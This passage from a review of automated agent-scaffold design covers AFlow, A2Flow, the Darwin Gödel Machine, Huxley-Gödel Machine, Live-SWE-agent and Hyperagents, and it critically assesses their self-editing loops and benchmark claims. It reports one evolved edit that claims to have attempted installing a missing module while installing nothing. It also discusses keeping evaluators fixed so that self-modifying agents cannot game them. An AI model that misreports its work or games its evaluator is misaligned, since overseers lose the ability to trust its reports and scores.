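A search may also fail to make up for specialist knowledge that nobody put in. In *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared an AFlow workflow with their own agent for planning satellite-image analysis. Their agent's layers follow the order in which experts do the work. It scored 0.63 out of 1 for choosing the essential tools, while AFlow scored 0.44. The team also built the test, so the gap may overstate their agent's advantage.

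People have to prepare the parts again for each new kind of task. According to the guide to the *AFlow* code, users need to set up operators for their dataset and write its scoring functions. Two years later, *MoFlow* (2026) still defines a separate pool of operators for each benchmark, partly to keep comparisons with older systems fair.

### Searching without hand-made operators

To answer the objection, Zhang and colleagues ran AFlow on GSM8K with every operator removed except Custom. It scored 93.1%, against 93.5% with all the operators. The meta-agent also built something like the Ensemble operator by itself. In its workflow, the worker model solves the problem by algebra, with a diagram and by estimation, and a fourth call compares the three answers. Zhang and colleagues call this a surprising sign of independent design.

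The result is less surprising given that the meta-agent's instructions recommend "review, revise, ensemble" and explain that an ensemble means generating several answers and voting or checking for a majority. Zhang and colleagues report no change to these instructions for the run without operators, so the run removed the code for the technique but apparently kept the description. GSM8K is also a poor benchmark for measuring the loss, because a plain call already scores 92.7%. The same experiment would have been much more informative on MATH or MBPP, where the operators that run code seem to matter most.

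A less prominent experiment comes closer to supporting the reply. For open-ended tasks, Zhang and colleagues deleted the named techniques from the instructions. They then asked for a 20,000-word novel, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had declined to write when asked directly. After eight rounds, the search had produced a workflow that drafts an outline, writes character profiles and then writes the book chapter by chapter. Three paid annotators gave the result 19.3 points out of 20, up from 2 for round 1. In a second test, on research proposals, the search added a call that evaluates the draft and another that refines it, which is Review and Revise under different names. The novel test used a single request. Splitting a long book into chapters is also an obvious idea, though nobody had suggested it.

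*A2Flow* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) aims to replace the whole hand-made kit with operators derived from solved examples. A model first writes operators for each example. For MATH, these include very narrow ones, such as a reader for stem-and-leaf plots. The model then groups similar operators and merges the groups over several rounds of reasoning until a few general operators remain. For MATH, they are Analyzer, Processor and Validator, each a plain model call with a one-sentence instruction. AFlow's search then builds workflows from the general operators.

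A2Flow averaged 81.5 on the same six benchmarks, against 79.6 for AFlow. However, Zhao and colleagues list AFlow's HumanEval score as 90.9, not the 94.7 originally reported. With the original score, A2Flow's lead shrinks from 1.9 points to 1.2.

The lead also doesn't come from the automatic operators alone. Zhao and colleagues added a memory that shows each operator everything the earlier ones produced. On MATH, their system scored 58.5% with the memory and 53.9% without it, while AFlow's hand-made kit scored 56.2%. The human-designed memory therefore more than accounts for the lead. General operators may need the extra context and do well with any sensible way of passing it on, but AFlow's operators never got the same memory, so we can't tell from this comparison.

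Zhao and colleagues' prompts also contain hints. At all three stages, the prompts give "execution, validation" as examples of the general operations wanted, and most of the resulting kits include an operator for checking the answer. The workflow that wins the search doesn't always use one. In a simulation of household chores, adding Validator to an early workflow made of Planner and Executor cut its practice score from 30.3% to 15.2%, a drop of five of the 33 practice tasks. The eventual winner used only Planner and Executor and scored 33.3%.

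Even so, A2Flow reduces the human contribution more clearly than the GSM8K run does. AFlow needs someone who knows that math calls for a Python interpreter and programming calls for tests. A2Flow needs solved examples, a scoring program and one set of extraction prompts. Zhao and colleagues used the same prompts for math, reading, programming, household chores and a crafting game, and A2Flow beat AFlow by about five to eight points on the chores and the game. The hints and the memory still contain supplied knowledge, but it is more general than a set of parts chosen for each benchmark.

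## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a coding agent that edits its own code

In Meta Agent Search and AFlow, people write the meta-agent, and it stays the same from the first round to the last. The scaffolds it produces may get better, but they never help to produce the next one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, removed this separation. Their system, DGM for short, is a coding agent that edits its own source code between rounds of testing. If an edit makes the agent a better programmer, it may also make the next edit better, and a growing share of the design would then come from the agent and not from the people who wrote its first version. (The team includes all three designers of Meta Agent Search. AFlow's first author is a different Zhang.)

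### From proof to testing

The idea is older than language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. One part of the program deals with the outside world while another searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the program's own code, the environment and the program's goal. Typically the goal is to maximize the reward that the program can expect over the rest of its life:

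$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine at the current time $t$, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. $E_\mu$ is the average over the ways the environment might respond. The machine searches for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now gives a higher $u$ than carrying on unchanged. When it finds both, it switches, and the new program may contain a different proof searcher. Schmidhuber calls the rewrites globally optimal because carrying on unchanged includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that it isn't worth waiting for one.

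The original Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, which rules out nearly every improvement to a coding agent built on a language model. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tool for running tests. Whether it helps depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool that suits one setup may hinder the agent in another. A proof would need axioms for predicting what the model will write when it is given the tool's output, and nobody has those. Running the agent with and without the tool gives an answer, but it is noisy and holds only for the tasks tested.

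Once testing replaces proof, someone or something has to judge the results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Much of its success depended on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand, as Schmidhuber, a co-author of the survey, pointed out in 1987. In the 1990s, he and others automated this judgment with the success-story algorithm, which undid a program's changes to itself unless the program had earned rewards faster since making them.

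Before DGM, three systems had used language models to rewrite their own code. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), a short human-written program uses a model to improve other programs, and is then applied to itself. The agent in *Gödel Agent* (2024) inspects and changes its own code in memory while it runs. SICA, from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), is the most similar to DGM and edits its whole code base. It improved from 17% to 53% on a random sample of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench whose problems people have checked are solvable. Its developers had trouble getting it to propose changes that were both new and feasible.

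### One cycle of the search

The seed is a single agent with two tools. One runs commands in a terminal, and the other views, creates and overwrites whole files. The model is frozen throughout. In the SWE-bench experiment it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both for solving tasks and for editing the agent's code. Each cycle goes like this:

1. DGM draws a parent from the archive, which at first holds only the seed.
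2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, following a prompt that Zhang and colleagues wrote.
3. The parent receives the proposal in the form of a bug report and carries it out in its own code. The edited version is the child.
4. The evaluator runs the child on 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140.
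5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low.

According to the paper's main text, the parent analyzes its own failures, but an appendix shows that o1 does this. The appendix also shows that o1 receives the benchmark's hidden tests, which the agent never receives, so o1 could in principle pass on the answers. Zhang and colleagues read through the logs and edits and found no sign of that.

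The draw in step 1 favors agents that score high and have few children. If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and has $n_i$ children that can still edit code, its weight in the draw is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. After nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as the weaker agent's. DGM therefore keeps selecting agents it has rarely chosen, including weak ones, and excludes only those with a perfect score.

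Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so the tests come in stages. A full run on SWE-bench produced 80 new agents, about half of which could still edit code. The run took about two weeks and cost $22,000.

### What the agent changed

Six edits separate the seed from the best SWE-bench agent:

- It checks each patch (a set of changes to the code) and tries again, up to three times in all, if the patch is empty or changes only test files.
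- The file tool can show selected lines.
- The file tool can replace one exact piece of text, where before it had to overwrite the whole file.
- When a conversation grows too long for the model, the scaffold summarizes the older part.
- The agent writes up to three candidate patches and runs the project's existing tests on each, and a judge picks the best.
- Each new attempt starts with the earlier patches and their test results in view, and the judge only breaks ties.

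The best Polyglot agent came from a separate run on programming exercises in six languages. It has much the same features, plus commands to insert text and undo an edit.

Without being instructed to, DGM added a file viewer that shows selected lines and a loop that tries again. These are two of the three things the engineer in the calendar example wrote by hand, so this is good evidence that a model can design this part of a scaffold.

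The seed did give some help, though. Its description of the file tool ends with "No partial/line-range edits or partial viewing are supported", which names the two features the search later added. The seed also already had a test runner, the third thing the calendar engineer wrote. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which reused this seed, describes one function in it that summarizes a project's tests and another that runs them and reports the results. The judge apparently came with the seed too, since the published edits call it but never write it. So for the fifth edit, the agent came up with the idea of writing several patches, and it carried out that idea by connecting parts that people had supplied, much as AFlow's meta-agent does with its operators.

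### The scores and what became of the benchmark

DGM raised its agent's score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, a human-designed agent that was then the best open-source system with a verified result, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model. On Polyglot, with o3-mini as the model, the DGM agent's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The Polyglot figures are for the full benchmark. On the small subset used to guide the search, the score had risen from 14.0% to 38.0%, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full benchmark. For SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues measured the winning agent on the same tasks they had used to select it, so the true gain there is probably somewhat less than 30 points.

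These scores are low by the standard of newer models. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang et al., 2025) reports that by November 2025 the 100-line Mini-SWE-Agent scored 74.2% on SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system that reached 78.3% with an open Qwen model on a standard set of 60 tasks, which DGM also uses in its first two stages.

Zhang and colleagues thought it likely that the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were in models' training data, and Wang and colleagues tested their best agent on a newer benchmark because of that concern. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, as Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Some of the problems had appeared in training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws probably affect the scores themselves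 more than comparisons between two scaffolds that run the same model, since memorized solutions help both scaffolds.

### Removing one component at a time

Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of DGM to find out which components matter. In the version without self-improvement, the seed agent makes every edit, so the editing agent never improves. This is roughly Meta Agent Search applied to coding agents. The version without an archive always edits the latest working agent. The greedy version keeps the archive but always picks the highest-scoring agent as the parent, as SICA does.

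| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-improvement | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy parent choice | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without an archive, the search makes almost no progress, because one bad edit spoils everything built on it. When a fixed, human-written agent edits the others, the search still gains 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the agent editing itself.

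The remaining 10 or 11 points are the best evidence that self-editing helps, but the two runs had different budgets. The full run on SWE-bench cost $22,000, and the run without self-improvement cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues observe that the cheaper search had leveled off, so more money might not have helped it much. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They report no other repeat runs, so we don't know how much the reduced versions' scores vary.

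### Other models, benchmarks and languages

Zhang and colleagues also put different models into the finished agents. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the seed agent solved 19.0% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The seed did no better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it was probably limiting the newer model.

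The Polyglot agent's gains barely transferred to other models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it scored 33.3%, against 32.0% for the seed, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet 36.8% against 35.6%. Gains of about one point are hard to tell from noise, though Zhang and colleagues read them as a sign that the improvements generalize. More likely, the search had mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models don't share. Meta Agent Search's agents also depended on the model they were designed for.

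Moving agents between benchmarks worked better. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the seed's 14.2% and nearly as well as the agent DGM developed on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the seed's 20.0%. In another test, an agent developed mainly on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one developed on all of them. Lucky selection or leaked answers can't easily explain a doubled score on a benchmark the search never used, but better ways of viewing and editing files would help on almost any programming task.

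### How much ingenuity DGM automates

Zhang and colleagues write that experts "painstakingly shaped" the best human-made agents, and that DGM "hints at a future in which such ingenuity is automated". They also attribute its results to self-improvement "without human intervention". That is true of the run itself, in which nobody chose the edits. But people designed the archive, the rule for selecting parents, the testing stages and the prompt for o1, and DGM can't change any of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the archive and the selection rule are fixed, and leave making them editable to future work.

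The case for self-improvement also assumes that an agent that scores higher on coding benchmarks is better at modifying itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper states this assumption openly. The reasoning is that modifying a coding agent means editing a code repository, which is the skill the benchmarks measure.

That argument covers carrying out a change, but deciding which change to make is a different skill, closer to research than to repair. Over a DGM run, the agent gets better at implementing changes, but o1 decides which ones to propose, and it is no better at this in round 80 than in round 1.

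### Whether a good score predicts good descendants

Wang and colleagues tested part of the assumption that high-scoring agents are the right ones to build on. After a search had finished, they compared each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. If the assumption holds, the two scores should be correlated. In DGM's searches, the correlation was 0.29 on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For SICA, it was 0.44 and 0.27, respectively. A correlation of 0.29 means that an agent's own score accounts for only about 8% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

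Scores from a few dozen tasks are noisy, which lowers the measured correlation, so the real relationship may be stronger. But even a high correlation wouldn't prove that better coders are better at self-modification. A child inherits its parent's code, so a strong parent will tend to have strong children even if a mediocre programmer makes the edits. DGM without self-improvement is a more direct test because the editor stays the same, and it suggests a real but moderate benefit.

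The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which Wang and colleagues built in response, judges an agent by its whole family. In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. HGM pools the test results of an agent's clade $C(a)$:

$$\widehat{CMP}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks passed by all agents in } C(a)}{\text{tasks attempted by all agents in } C(a)}$$

HGM estimates each agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP), which takes its descendants' results into account, so an agent with a modest score can become a favored parent if its children do well. HGM draws a random number for each agent from a range centered near this estimate and picks the agent with the highest number as the parent. The range is wide when there are few results and narrow when there are many. HGM also tests agents one task at a time, so a child that fails its first few tasks stops using the budget.

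The pooled estimate predicted the best descendant much better, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left the branch containing the best descendant out of the estimate, so that the estimate did not include the result it was meant to predict. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. When every agent counts equally, the SWE-bench correlation drops to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44.

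The HGM paper also proves a theorem that connects HGM to Schmidhuber's machine. Someone who knew the true CMP, the expected score of the best agent an ancestor will eventually lead to, could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that searching for proofs uses no resources and that only the final agent matters. HGM has only a rough estimate of CMP, so the theorem gives little indication of how well it will do in practice.

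Wang and colleagues ran HGM, DGM and SICA from the same seed, with GPT-5 editing the agents and GPT-5 mini solving the SWE-bench tasks. Each search could use up to 800 task attempts. The seed solved 24 of the 60 tasks, and HGM reached 34, DGM 32 and SICA 30, although SICA broke down with repeated errors before it had used half its budget. On Polyglot, with Qwen models, HGM scored 30.5%, DGM 27.1% and SICA 25.4%, up from 20.3%. HGM had a clearer advantage in computing time, using 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench compared with DGM's 1,231. That advantage comes entirely from a better rule for running the search, which researchers devised.

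A larger experiment supports the reply more strongly. Wang and colleagues removed the file-editing tool from the seed, leaving little more than a terminal, and gave HGM 8,000 task attempts on all of SWE-bench Verified. The score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. They then tested the final agent on 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a related set, that the search had not used. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the seed and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a well-known human-designed scaffold, all with the same model. The search had caught up with SWE-agent from a minimal seed, although it improved on that seed by only about five points.

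Some of the evolved code is not useful. One edit that Wang and colleagues single out as interesting adds a step for fixing errors automatically. When a Python module is missing, the step writes a message that it "would attempt to install" the module, installs nothing, and reports that it has attempted a fix. A search that selects by score does not favor removing such code if it is harmless.

### Changing the scaffold during a task

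Xia and colleagues do without the search. Their Live-SWE-agent starts as Mini-SWE-Agent, whose only tool is a terminal, and the model writes more tools as scripts while it works on a task. On one issue in a library catalog, the test cases were in a specialized binary format, so the model wrote a program that displays catalog records in readable form. Such a tool is too narrow for a general-purpose scaffold, and a search over many tasks would be unlikely to keep it.

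People supply only text: an opening prompt that explains how to create a tool and gives examples, and a short message after every step prompting the model to consider whether a new tool would help. The system keeps no archive and doesn't score candidates, and the tools disappear when the task ends.

With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, and the average cost per issue rose from $0.56 to $0.68. Three other models gained about three points each. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, Live-SWE-agent scored 45.8%, against 43.6% for SWE-agent, which has close to 7,000 lines of code. Xia and colleagues don't report how Mini-SWE-Agent scores on SWE-Bench Pro without the new tools, so the tools may not be the reason for the higher score.

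They also compare Live-SWE-agent with the two systems that search, HGM and DGM, on the same 60 tasks. Live-SWE-agent scored 65.0%, HGM 56.7% and DGM 53.3%. But Live-SWE-agent ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the other two figures come from Wang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5 mini, so much of the gap may be due to the model. Live-SWE-agent's clearer advantage is that it needs no search beforehand, while the other two used hundreds of processor-hours.

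On a sample of 50 issues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% with no tool-making, 64% with the opening instructions alone, and 76% when the reminder followed every step. The model made about three tools per issue with or without the reminder, so the reminder seems to have improved the choice of tools more than their number. The reminder added only six solved issues, which is a small basis for that conclusion. If it holds, one very general sentence written by a person made most of the difference, and it works only with a model that can act on it. GPT-5-Nano, a much weaker model, fell from 44% to 14% with the same instructions, often because it got stuck in a loop.

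## Hyperagents: the improvement procedure becomes editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) edits its own code, but o1 chooses each edit by following a human-written prompt that the agent can't change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) makes this step editable too. Its first author, Jenny Zhang, also led the work on DGM. A revision in November 2026 added a control that makes the paper's central result much more convincing.

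### The regress of improvers

A fixed meta-agent limits a search because it makes only the kinds of changes that its design leads it to consider. Someone could add a second meta-agent to improve the first, but the second would then be fixed, and each further level would need another human design. Zhang and colleagues avoid this regress by letting the meta-agent edit itself.

DGM already does this to some extent, but its self-editing helps only when the tasks involve programming. In the paper's example, an agent that got better at writing poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at modifying its own code. DGM also prompts o1 for general coding abilities, such as tools that work in any repository, and these are of little use to an agent that judges research papers.

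Other systems handle the regress differently. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) revises both an agent's written skills and the procedure that revises them. Metaⁿ, which *Dalek* (2026) describes in one line, applies a fixed operation recursively to its input, and convergence determines the number of levels.

### One program that contains its own editor

A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta-agent, which edits code. The meta-agent can edit either part, including its own instructions. The system DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H) evolves such programs. It keeps DGM's archive, staged tests and rule for drawing parents almost unchanged, but the parent's meta-agent proposes the edits instead of a separate model. The meta-agent receives the locations of the code and earlier evaluation results, along with the number of rounds left, and edits a copy of the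 whole program. If DGM-H later draws the new program as a parent, that program's edited meta-agent makes the next edit.

The seed is simple. Its task agent passes the task to the frozen model in one call and asks for an answer in JSON, a standard data format. The meta-agent's entire instruction is "Modify any part of the codebase at", followed by the location. The meta-agent has a terminal and a file editor, which already includes the viewing and editing commands that DGM had to add for itself.

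The seed's instruction mentions only the first of the meta-agent's three inputs. It leaves out where the evaluation results are and how many rounds remain, so the first meta-agent makes its edits with little to guide it. This matters because several of the experiments use this meta-agent as the baseline.

### How the program gained a memory

In one run, DGM-H worked on paper review and robot control together. The meta-agent added a performance tracker to the program. The tracker saves every generation's score and compares the average of the last five generations with the average of the five before. The meta-agent also added a memory, a file of dated notes that later meta-agents read before making changes.

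The meta-agent's notes on paper review show how this worked. The task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. According to one note, generation 55 judged 63% of the papers correctly but accepted only 25% of them, while generation 64 judged 61% correctly and accepted 53%. The meta-agent planned to combine generation 55's strictness with generation 64's balance. Generation 66 then accepted 94% of the papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. In its next note, the meta-agent attributed this to an overcorrection in generation 65. Three minutes later it recorded a remedy: explicit grounds for rejection, numerical thresholds, and rejection as the default in borderline cases.

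Nobody had asked for this log, which is similar to one an engineer might keep. But the meta-agent reads too much into small differences. If each score comes from about 100 papers, 63% and 61% are statistically indistinguishable. The acceptance rates are a much clearer signal, and the remedy addressed those.

Zhang and colleagues stress that they requested none of these features. However, they chose to give the meta-agent the results and the number of rounds left. It needed that number to write itself one piece of advice, which was to attempt fundamental changes when more than five rounds remain and only cautious ones in the last two.

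### Coding, paper review and robot rewards

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report medians. On Polyglot's programming exercises, they used the same models as DGM and the same number of rounds, 80. Although DGM-H's instructions don't mention programming, it raised its score on the full benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%. That gain was slightly larger than DGM's, but DGM-H started and finished lower.

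The other main experiment covered two domains in one run of 100 rounds, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 making the edits. In paper review, GPT-4o predicted conference decisions. In robot reward design, Claude wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. The practice task was to make the robot walk forward, and the held-out task was to make it raise its torso as high as possible, for which jumping works better than standing tall.

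| Version | Paper review (accuracy) | Robot reward design (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0% | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 71% | 0.372 |
| DGM-H, meta-agent fixed | 0% | 0.213 |
| DGM-H, no archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0% | 0.000 |
| DGM with prompt rewritten by people | 59% | 0.348 |
| Human-made baseline | 63% | 0.348 |

(All scores are on held-out tasks. The human-made baselines are a published AI reviewer and a reward for height alone, which makes the robot stand tall.)

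The gain from 0% to 71% looks larger than it is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the seed scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format. An agent that accepted nearly every paper was right 49% of the time, so about 50 of the 71 points require no judgment about papers. The lead over the human-made reviewer is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for DGM-H runs from 59% to 75%. DGM-H also had 200 papers with known decisions for practice and selection, and it could use them to adjust how often it accepts.

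When the seed's meta-agent makes every edit, the median run still scores 0% on paper review after 100 rounds, presumably because the answers are still in the wrong format. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sustained progress requires improving the meta-agent. But this baseline keeps the uninformative one-line instruction throughout, and a person could probably have fixed much of the problem by adding a sentence about where to find the results. The experiment does show that DGM-H can recover from a poor starting instruction on its own.

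In a tougher comparison, people rewrote DGM's prompt for o1 to suit the new domains, and the prompt stayed fixed during the run. DGM-H scored higher in both domains, but neither difference is statistically significant, and five runs per method could easily be too few to detect a real one. In the robot task, DGM-H's agents nearly always found rewards that make the robot jump, while the adapted DGM's agents often produced rewards that only make it stand tall.

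The original DGM fails outside programming until someone rewrites its prompt, while DGM-H uses the same seed and instruction in every domain. Even matching the DGM with the rewritten prompt therefore helps answer the objection that people supplied the intelligence. The model also wrote the task knowledge that an engineer would normally put in a scaffold. For the robot, it listed the variables that the simulator provides, which stopped the reward functions from crashing on invented ones. For paper review, it replaced the instruction to be "rigorous" with a checklist of weaknesses and a decision rule. People still had to collect the papers and decisions, choose the simulator and define the scores.

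### Moving the meta-agent to a new domain

If the meta-agent has become better at improving agents in general, it should also help in a domain it has never seen. Zhang and colleagues reserved the grading of solutions to olympiad mathematics problems for this test. The task agent reads a problem, a candidate solution, reference solutions and the grading guidelines, then gives 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

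From each of the five runs on papers and robots, they moved one hyperagent to the new domain. They picked the one whose descendants had improved most on it, not the one with the highest score. For a hyperagent $i$ with descendants $D(i)$, the measure is

$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j \in D(i)} (\alpha_j - \alpha_i)\,0.6^{\,d(i,j)}$$

where $\alpha$ is an agent's score and $d(i,j)$ is the number of generations between $i$ and $j$. A gain three generations later therefore counts for much less than an immediate one. The idea resembles the Huxley-Gödel Machine's use of descendants' results.

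The meta-agent then had 50 rounds to produce a better grader and could not itself change during that time. The seed's meta-agent achieved a median gain of zero, while the transferred hyperagents went from 0% to 63%. Agents transferred from the adapted DGM gained nothing.

In the March version, the task agent moved along with the meta-agent, so either could have caused the gain. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) explain in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that if two scaffolds both score zero but one is much easier to repair, any meta-agent will gain more from that one, and the gain may look like skill. To show that a later meta-agent is better, researchers need to run it and the earlier one from identical starting points with the same budget. Chen and colleagues found that only four of 26 studies claiming a better improvement procedure had done this. They judged that the Hyperagents transfer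 test, as it stood in October, did not qualify.

In the November revision, Zhang and colleagues separated the two parts by removing either the task-agent edits or the meta-agent edits that had produced each transferred hyperagent. This reset the corresponding part to the seed's version.

| What moved | Gain in each of five runs (points) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 | 10 |
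| Meta-agent only | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 | 62 |
| Both | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 | 63 |

The evolved meta-agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit, and even its worst run beat the best run of the seed's meta-agent by 42 points. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can improve the procedure by which it designs scaffolds. Both meta-agents start with the same task agent and run for the same number of rounds, but their compute budgets may still differ because an evolved meta-agent can make more model calls in a round.

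It is less clear how sophisticated the improvement is. Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to features such as memory and performance tracking, but they did not test this by removing the features one at a time. The seed's grader also failed because of its answer format, so part of the 62 points comes from fixing that. A meta-agent that only checks the results before editing might do nearly as well. The experiment did not include a fixed meta-agent with a decent human-written instruction for this domain, so we don't know whether the evolved procedure beats one an engineer could write in ten minutes.

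Two other same-start tests gave mixed results. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), an updated improver added 7.2 points to a system, while the original improver added 4.9 to the same system. Gains still shrank from round to round, falling by the fifth to 1.4 points on the updated path and 0.7 on the other. In AIDE², according to Chen and colleagues, an improver discovered by the system finished at 0.780 and a human-engineered one at 0.782, a result the researchers called inconclusive.

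Zhang and colleagues also tested whether improvements compound when the meta-agent keeps changing in the new domain. After 200 rounds of math grading, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached 64% and those that began with the seed reached 61%, a difference that is not statistically significant. So a transferred meta-agent gives the search a large head start, but there is little sign that it raises the score the search can eventually reach.

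In a last experiment, DGM-H started from a transferred meta-agent and ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader. It raised accuracy on the 100 held-out solutions from 67% to 70%, and on the whole benchmark, which includes the solutions used in the search, from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new grader is better at recognizing partly correct solutions. Its instructions also include the approximate share of solutions that should receive each grade, such as 6% for 6 points. Including these shares helps on this benchmark but could make the grader less accurate on a different set of solutions.

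### How far the regress has ended

Zhang and colleagues list which parts DGM-H can edit and which lie outside its reach. The comparison with DGM shows how far the boundary has moved:

| Part | DGM | DGM-H |
|---|---|---|
| Code that solves the tasks | Editable | Editable |
| Code that carries out an edit | Editable | Editable |
| Instructions for choosing an edit | Fixed | Editable |
| Rule for selecting parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in one side experiment |
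| Tasks and evaluator | Fixed | Fixed |
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed |
| Number of rounds | Fixed | Fixed |

DGM-H ends the regress only for the part that proposes changes, since no higher meta-agent has to improve it. People wrote the evaluator, and its scores determine which meta-agents make further edits. Zhang and colleagues keep the evaluator fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming it, and to make runs comparable. They add that every real system has some fixed boundary, if only its hardware.

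Later work has mostly kept the boundary in the same place. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), one agent edits both itself and a second agent that designs optimization algorithms. People supply the scoring, and the rule for selecting parents comes from DGM and Hyperagents. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also lets the system replace its own graders, after checking each replacement against fixed labels. Chen and colleagues report that its evolved proof writer beat a human-engineered one only when the judging panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08. An editable evaluator therefore makes it harder to tell whether the agent has improved.

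### Letting the system choose its own parents

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also made the rule for selecting parents editable. The search began with random selection, and the most recently added agent chose the parents for each round. The held-out score, averaged over paper review and robot rewards, rose from 0.030 for the seed to 0.491. Random selection throughout reached 0.428, and the usual handcrafted rule reached 0.532. None of these differences is statistically significant, so the experiment can't establish a ranking.

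Within a few rounds, every run had produced a version of the upper confidence bound, a well-known rule that adds a bonus to options the search has rarely tried. Some runs later added bonuses for diversity or increased exploration when progress stalled. Zhang and colleagues think this complexity made the rules less reliable. Giving the latest agent control of the rule may also have hurt performance, because a bad change takes effect at once, regardless of the agent's score. The model can evidently apply standard techniques, but it didn't consistently use them to produce a better rule than the one people had designed.

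### What the experiments leave open

Zhang and colleagues write that DGM-H could "potentially" improve itself on any computable task, but they don't claim to have shown unbounded progress. The tasks stay the same throughout a run, and hyperagents can't change how the outer loop selects or evaluates them. Improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds. The paper suggests this may be due to the fixed tasks and scores.

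They also did not compare methods at a matched budget. A run of 100 rounds uses about 84 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), but evolved agents may use more calls per round than the seed agent. In paper review, the score measures agreement with past acceptance decisions, not the quality of a review, and GPT-4o may have memorized some of those decisions. The robot experiments cover one robot and two tasks.

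## Meta-Harness and Self-Harness: rewriting a scaffold from records of its failures

An engineer who wants to fix a scaffold usually starts by reading what the agent did. The earlier searches showed the meta-agent little of this, usually only scores, a log of wrong answers, or the record of a single failed task. In 2026 several teams began giving a general coding agent the source code and scores of every earlier scaffold, along with a full record of each run. The coding agent decides what to read and can then rewrite any part of the scaffold.

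### The Meta-Harness loop

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, described the plainest version of this in March. Their meta-agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The loop has very little structure:

1. The evaluator runs the seed scaffolds on the practice tasks. It saves each one's code, scores and run records (prompts, tool calls and model outputs) in a folder.
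2. The meta-agent searches the folders with ordinary terminal commands and writes a few new scaffolds, each a single Python file.
3. A quick test discards any scaffold that doesn't load.
4. The evaluator runs the others and saves their folders, and the loop returns to step 2.

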